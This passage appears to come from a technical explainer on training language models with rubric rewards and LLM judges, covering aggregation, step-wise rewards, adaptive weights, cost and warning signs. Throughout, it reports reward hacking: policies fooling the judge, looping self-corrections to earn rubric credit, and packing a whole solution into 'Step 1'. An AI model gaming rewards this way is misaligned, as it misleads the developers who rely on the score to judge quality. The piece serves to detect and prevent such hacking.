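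3. A formula, or the judge itself, combines the results into one reward between 0 and 1.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards with one another and updates the policy.

As a fifth step, a careful developer periodically has a different judge, one not used in training, score the policy's responses to new prompts. Liu and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, but their policies learned to fool that judge too, so people should also read some of the responses. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o mini, for both training and evaluation.

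The judge can also have information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy sees only a question about a scientific document, while the judge also gets the relevant passage. The judge can then check facts it never learned, and the policy can't copy them from the passage.

### Adding up the rubric, or leaving it to the judge

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both using reference answers. Each criterion is labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

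In explicit aggregation, the judge checks every criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted sum described earlier, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10.

One of their medical prompts shows how hard it is to set the weights. A 65-kilogram man has severe acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. Here is how explicit aggregation would score two invented responses, one that recommends the full 780 and one that recommends 150 with a short reason:

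| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | | met |
| Shows the working before reducing the dose | 0.7 | unclear | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | |
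| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | | met |
| **Reward** | | **0.38 or 0.51** | **0.49** |

The response with the dangerous dose shows its working but never reduces the dose. If the judge is lenient on that one criterion, the dangerous response scores higher than the safe one. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once could give the dose more weight than everything else, but it isn't guaranteed to.

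Implicit aggregation did better overall. Compared with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect how GPT-4o mini applies the grading criteria, although the criteria came from physicians. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller, but scoring multiple-choice answers doesn't depend on a judge's assessment.

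A second experiment, trained on HealthBench's own prompts, helps to separate the rubric from the reference answer:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Giving o3-mini a reference answer when it wrote rubrics added 3.5 points, more than the 2.3-point difference between using rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without one and using rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one.

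Rubrics also made the judge's size less important. With judges of several sizes, policies scored from 25.0% to 27.9% when the judge had a rubric and from 22.0% to 25.4% when it didn't. The biggest gain, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge, about the same size as the policy. Writing the criteria in advance seems to partly make up for a weaker judge.

### Right answers by wrong routes

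AutoRubric showed that rubrics can help even when a program can check the answer. Suppose each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. One policy, trained only on final answers, undid the individual moves but counted each as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still correct, because any two rounds bring a point back to where it was.

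The example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which sorts such solutions into six types, including unproven assumptions and lucky coincidences like this one. In a "miracle step", the right result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. The policy may have memorized the result. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

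Their Rubric Reward Model is a judge for such solutions, and they built it in three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric had to accept any valid method and to require a stated link between one step and the next. The team dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong.
2. Gemini used these rubrics to score solutions of varying quality from 0 to 10.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to write an analysis and a score like Gemini's, and then practiced with PPO for a reward of $1 - |\hat{s} - s|/10$, where $s$ is Gemini's score and $\hat{s}$ is its own.

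The policy also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, so the judge was no larger than the policy. But the judge had a rubric from a much stronger model and had practiced using rubrics. It apparently also needed to write less than the policy. The maximum length was 2,048 tokens for training the judge and 4,096 for training the policy, though these are limits, not measured lengths.

Mang and colleagues trained one policy on the judge's scores and another on final answers, with the same settings and about 9,000 problems. They then gave each policy 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024, a high-school competition. The policy trained on the judge's scores reached a correct answer through sound reasoning at least once on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the policy trained on final answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions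 contained more written steps.

The advantage was smaller with fewer attempts, and few people will sample 1,024 solutions. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged which reasoning was sound, so the policy might only have learned to produce solutions that Gemini accepts. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of human annotators, and the comparison showed no bias toward the rubric-trained policy. Gemini accepted 1 of 153 flawed solutions from that policy and 8 of 152 from the other, and it rejected about one in six sound solutions from each.

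The experiment can't separate the value of the rubric from the value of Gemini's scores. Among the correct answers that the judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% had flawed reasoning, and a longer run could push the policy toward such solutions.

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward entirely, but developers can also combine it with a rubric reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards outperformed either one alone.

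### Rewarding steps instead of whole responses

Even a judge that reads every step usually returns one score for the whole response. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often that score is wrong for individual steps. They took 1,000 math solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model check each step. In solutions with the correct answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right. A single score per response would reinforce the 350 wrong steps and penalize the 1,622 right ones.

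The 49.9% probably overstates how much good work goes unrewarded. The checker had instructions to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so any step that follows logically from an earlier mistake still counts as right.

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to have the policy number its steps and to have the judge name the step to which each criterion applies. Meeting a criterion adds to that step's score, and falling into a listed pitfall subtracts from it. If response $i$ has answer reward $r_i$, and its step $k$ has rubric score $d_{k,i}$, every token in that step gets the advantage

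$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(d_k)}{\mathrm{std}(d_k)}.$$

The second term compares step 2 with step 2 of the other responses, step 3 with step 3, and so on.

For example, one training problem gives $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$ and asks for $xy + 1/(xy)$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12$, so the answer is 10. The rubric rewards multiplying, expanding and solving, and it lists forgetting the 2 as a pitfall. Suppose eight responses all use three steps, and four of them forget the 2 and answer 12. The answer term is +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the others. Everyone multiplied correctly, so the rubric term for step 1 is 0. For steps 2 and 3, it is +1 in the correct responses and −1 in the others:

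| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong responses | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The method penalizes the mistake most, but the correct first step still gets −1 in the wrong responses. This does little harm here because the same step gets +1 in the other four responses. Comparing steps across responses also assumes that step 2 serves a similar purpose in each one, which won't hold when the policy tries different methods.

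With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the step-wise method averaged 72.5% on six math benchmarks, compared with 69.0% for rubric rewards on whole responses. With 32 billion parameters, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%. Numbering the steps alone lowered the average only slightly (67.3% with numbers and 67.9% without, in a run with no rubrics), although Kenton and colleagues found that it hurt accuracy. But the method needed to compare each step across responses. When it didn't, criteria that every response met still earned credit, the policy put its entire solution into "Step 1" to get that credit, and the average fell to 56.8%.

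The policy trained with whole-response rubric rewards also fell into loops of self-correction or repetition in 48.1% of its AIME 2025 responses, and many of these never reached an answer. Only 24.2% of the looping responses were correct, compared with 53.4% of the rest. Step-wise rewards lowered the looping rate to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues attribute the looping to reward hacking, since a response can earn rubric credit by visibly rechecking its work.

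That may be right, but the untrained model looped in 56.8% of its responses by the same measure, which counts repeated headings and duplicate paragraphs as well as self-correction. The use of phrases like "wait, actually" changed more clearly, rising from an average of 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 with whole-response rewards and 14.8 with step-wise ones. Xie and colleagues give no figure for a policy trained only on answers, so part of the increase could come from reinforcement learning in general.

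A small judge was enough for most of the gain. Replacing the default 20-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-4B, half the size of the policy, lowered the average from 72.5% to 71.0%. This was still higher than the average with whole-response rewards from the larger judge. However, the policy also received a reward for the correct answer, which the judge's errors couldn't affect, so a small judge would be much riskier as the only source of reward.

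Agents that search and read over many turns have the same problem on a larger scale. A rubric score for an agent's final report gives every turn the same advantage, whether or not it helped satisfy the rubric (*Dr.Credit*, 2026).

### Why errors among the best responses matter most

As a policy improves, the judge has to compare better and better responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this means for a judge that makes mistakes. Their starting point is the known solution to training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the starting policy is $\pi_0$ and the judge's score is $r$, the ideal trained policy is

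$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential makes high-scoring responses far more common. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy draws about 40% of its responses from the top tenth by score and only 0.4% from the bottom tenth. The judge's mistakes about low-scoring responses hardly matter because the policy rarely writes them.

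Now imagine a judge that ranks half of the responses correctly and the other half in reverse order. From Zhang and colleagues' formula, we can calculate how often the trained policy's response would truly be better than one from the starting policy:

| Judge | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 81% | 95% |
| Reverses the worse half | 79% | 95% |
| Reverses the better half | 63% | 55% |

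As $\beta$ falls, the policy keeps improving with the first two judges, but it hacks the third and gets worse. All three cases assume that the judge's score depends only on true quality. A real judge also reacts to things like length, so its errors won't be confined to one range of quality.

A rubric often gives two very good responses the same score, so Zhang and colleagues refine it in rounds. They collect responses from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 compares this pair and turns differences in quality into new or stricter criteria. In one medical example, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had done.

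The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 compared the results with responses from the standard Qwen3-8B:

| Rubric | Health, wins | HealthBench | Finance, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
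| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

On general prompts from Chatbot Arena, one great pair appears to do better than four (42.24% against 34.7%). But the same row also lists 42.24% for finance, so the figure may be a copying mistake.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so that differences in taste would not affect the experiment. HealthBench is a better guide to real quality because physicians wrote its criteria, and it gives nearly the same order. In health, reinforcement learning was worthwhile only with refined rubrics. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses gave a win rate of 25.8%, higher than reinforcement learning with the unrefined rubrics.

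Refinement delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When both responses came from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the final refined rubrics only 47.9%. Ties count as errors, so a rubric can score below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Giving more weight to what the policy still gets wrong

A criterion that the policy almost always meets has little left to teach it, so several recent methods change the weights during training. *CompoWorld* (2026) bases them on the share $p_j$ of the current group that meets criterion $j$:

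$$\alpha_j = \frac{\lambda + (1 - p_j)}{\sum_k \big[\lambda + (1 - p_k)\big]}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and three criteria that 90%, 50% and 10% of the responses meet, the weights are about 0.11, 0.33 and 0.56. The constant $\lambda$ keeps every criterion in the reward, so the policy loses reward if it stops meeting a criterion it has already learned. A criterion that no response meets gets the highest weight but has no effect, so the policy can't learn from it until some responses meet it.

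This formula ignores importance, so a rarely met point of style could outweigh a safety warning that most responses include. *MetaRubric* (2026) multiplies fixed base weights for four levels of severity by an adjustment that depends on the policy's errors. Because each rubric belongs to a single prompt, one criterion produces too few errors to be reliable, so the method pools criteria that play the same role. It measures the errors in a separate grading pass rather than from the training reward.

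Both methods assume that the criteria that the policy often fails are sound. Policies also fail criteria that are vague or wrong, or that the judge misreads. Giving these faulty criteria more weight makes the reward worse, so someone should read the criteria that gain the most weight.

Better weights may bring only small gains. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that the judge chose for each task with one fixed set. The fixed weights did as well or slightly better on safety for all three models. Neither experiment tested weights that change as the policy improves, but both suggest getting the criteria right before tuning the weights.

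### What the judging costs

The cost depends on how many verdicts a run needs and how long each one is. Suppose a run has 500 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,000 responses. The longest and shortest reasoning that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 982 and 43 tokens:

| Method | Verdicts | Tokens at 982 each | Tokens at 43 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 8,000 | 7.9 million | 0.34 million |
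| A separate call for each of 7.5 criteria | 60,000 | 59 million | 2.6 million |
| Every pair of responses in a group | 60,000 | 59 million | 2.6 million |
| Pairs around a ring | 8,000 | 7.9 million | 0.34 million |

The figure of 7.5 criteria is the average in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets. A group of 16 responses has $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ pairs. Arranging the responses in a ring reduces this to 16 comparisons, because the judge compares each response only with the next one, and the last with the first. But the judge then compares each response with only two others, so a mediocre response between two bad ones wins both comparisons and looks as good as the best in the group. Shuffling the ring and going around it again helps, but doubles the number of comparisons.

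The computation needed to generate text depends on model size too. It is roughly proportional to tokens times parameters, so 982 tokens from a 4-billion-parameter judge take about as much computation as 280 from a 14-billion-parameter one. The table also omits the computation the judge uses to read the prompt, the rubric and the response before each verdict. For a 43-token judgement, reading may well take more computation than writing.

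Shortening the judge's reasoning to save compute isn't worthwhile if the policy hacks the judge, as it did with Liu and colleagues' 43-token judge. Using a rubric is a better way to save compute. Mang and colleagues used one call to Gemini per problem to write the rubric, and they estimate that having Gemini score every step of ten solutions directly would have taken about 200 calls.

### Warning signs during training

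Since the training score can't reveal reward hacking, developers need other measurements, and they should take each one before training starts. Otherwise they might blame the reward for a fault the policy already had, like the looping in Qwen3-8B.

They should also read a random sample of the responses the judge scores highest, since training makes the policy produce more responses like these. If a fault affects 5% of those responses, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

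| Warning sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises but quality doesn't | Score saved versions of the policy with an unrelated judge, and have people compare some responses | Go back to the best version, and retrain the judge on responses that fooled it |
| Most responses in a group get the same score | Record the share of groups with no difference in reward | Refine the rubric on the two best responses, or use a finer scale |
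| Score differences are tiny and change when the judge runs again | Judge the same responses several times | Average several verdicts, or skip groups where the differences are mostly noise |
| Responses get longer or keep correcting themselves | Count revision phrases, repeated headings and unfinished responses | Reward steps separately, and remove criteria that pay for visible effort |
| Answers are right but the reasoning isn't | Have people check the steps in a sample of correct answers | Add a rubric for the reasoning to the reward for the answer |
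| Responses to different prompts start to look alike | Compare opening lines and structure across prompts | Return to an earlier version, and compare several responses at once for originality |
| One criterion's pass rate jumps suddenly | Read responses that have just begun to pass | Rewrite the criterion so that the new trick fails |
| The judge writes less or returns invalid scores | Record its reasoning length and the share of unreadable verdicts | Retrain the judge on recent responses, and leave invalid scores out of the update |
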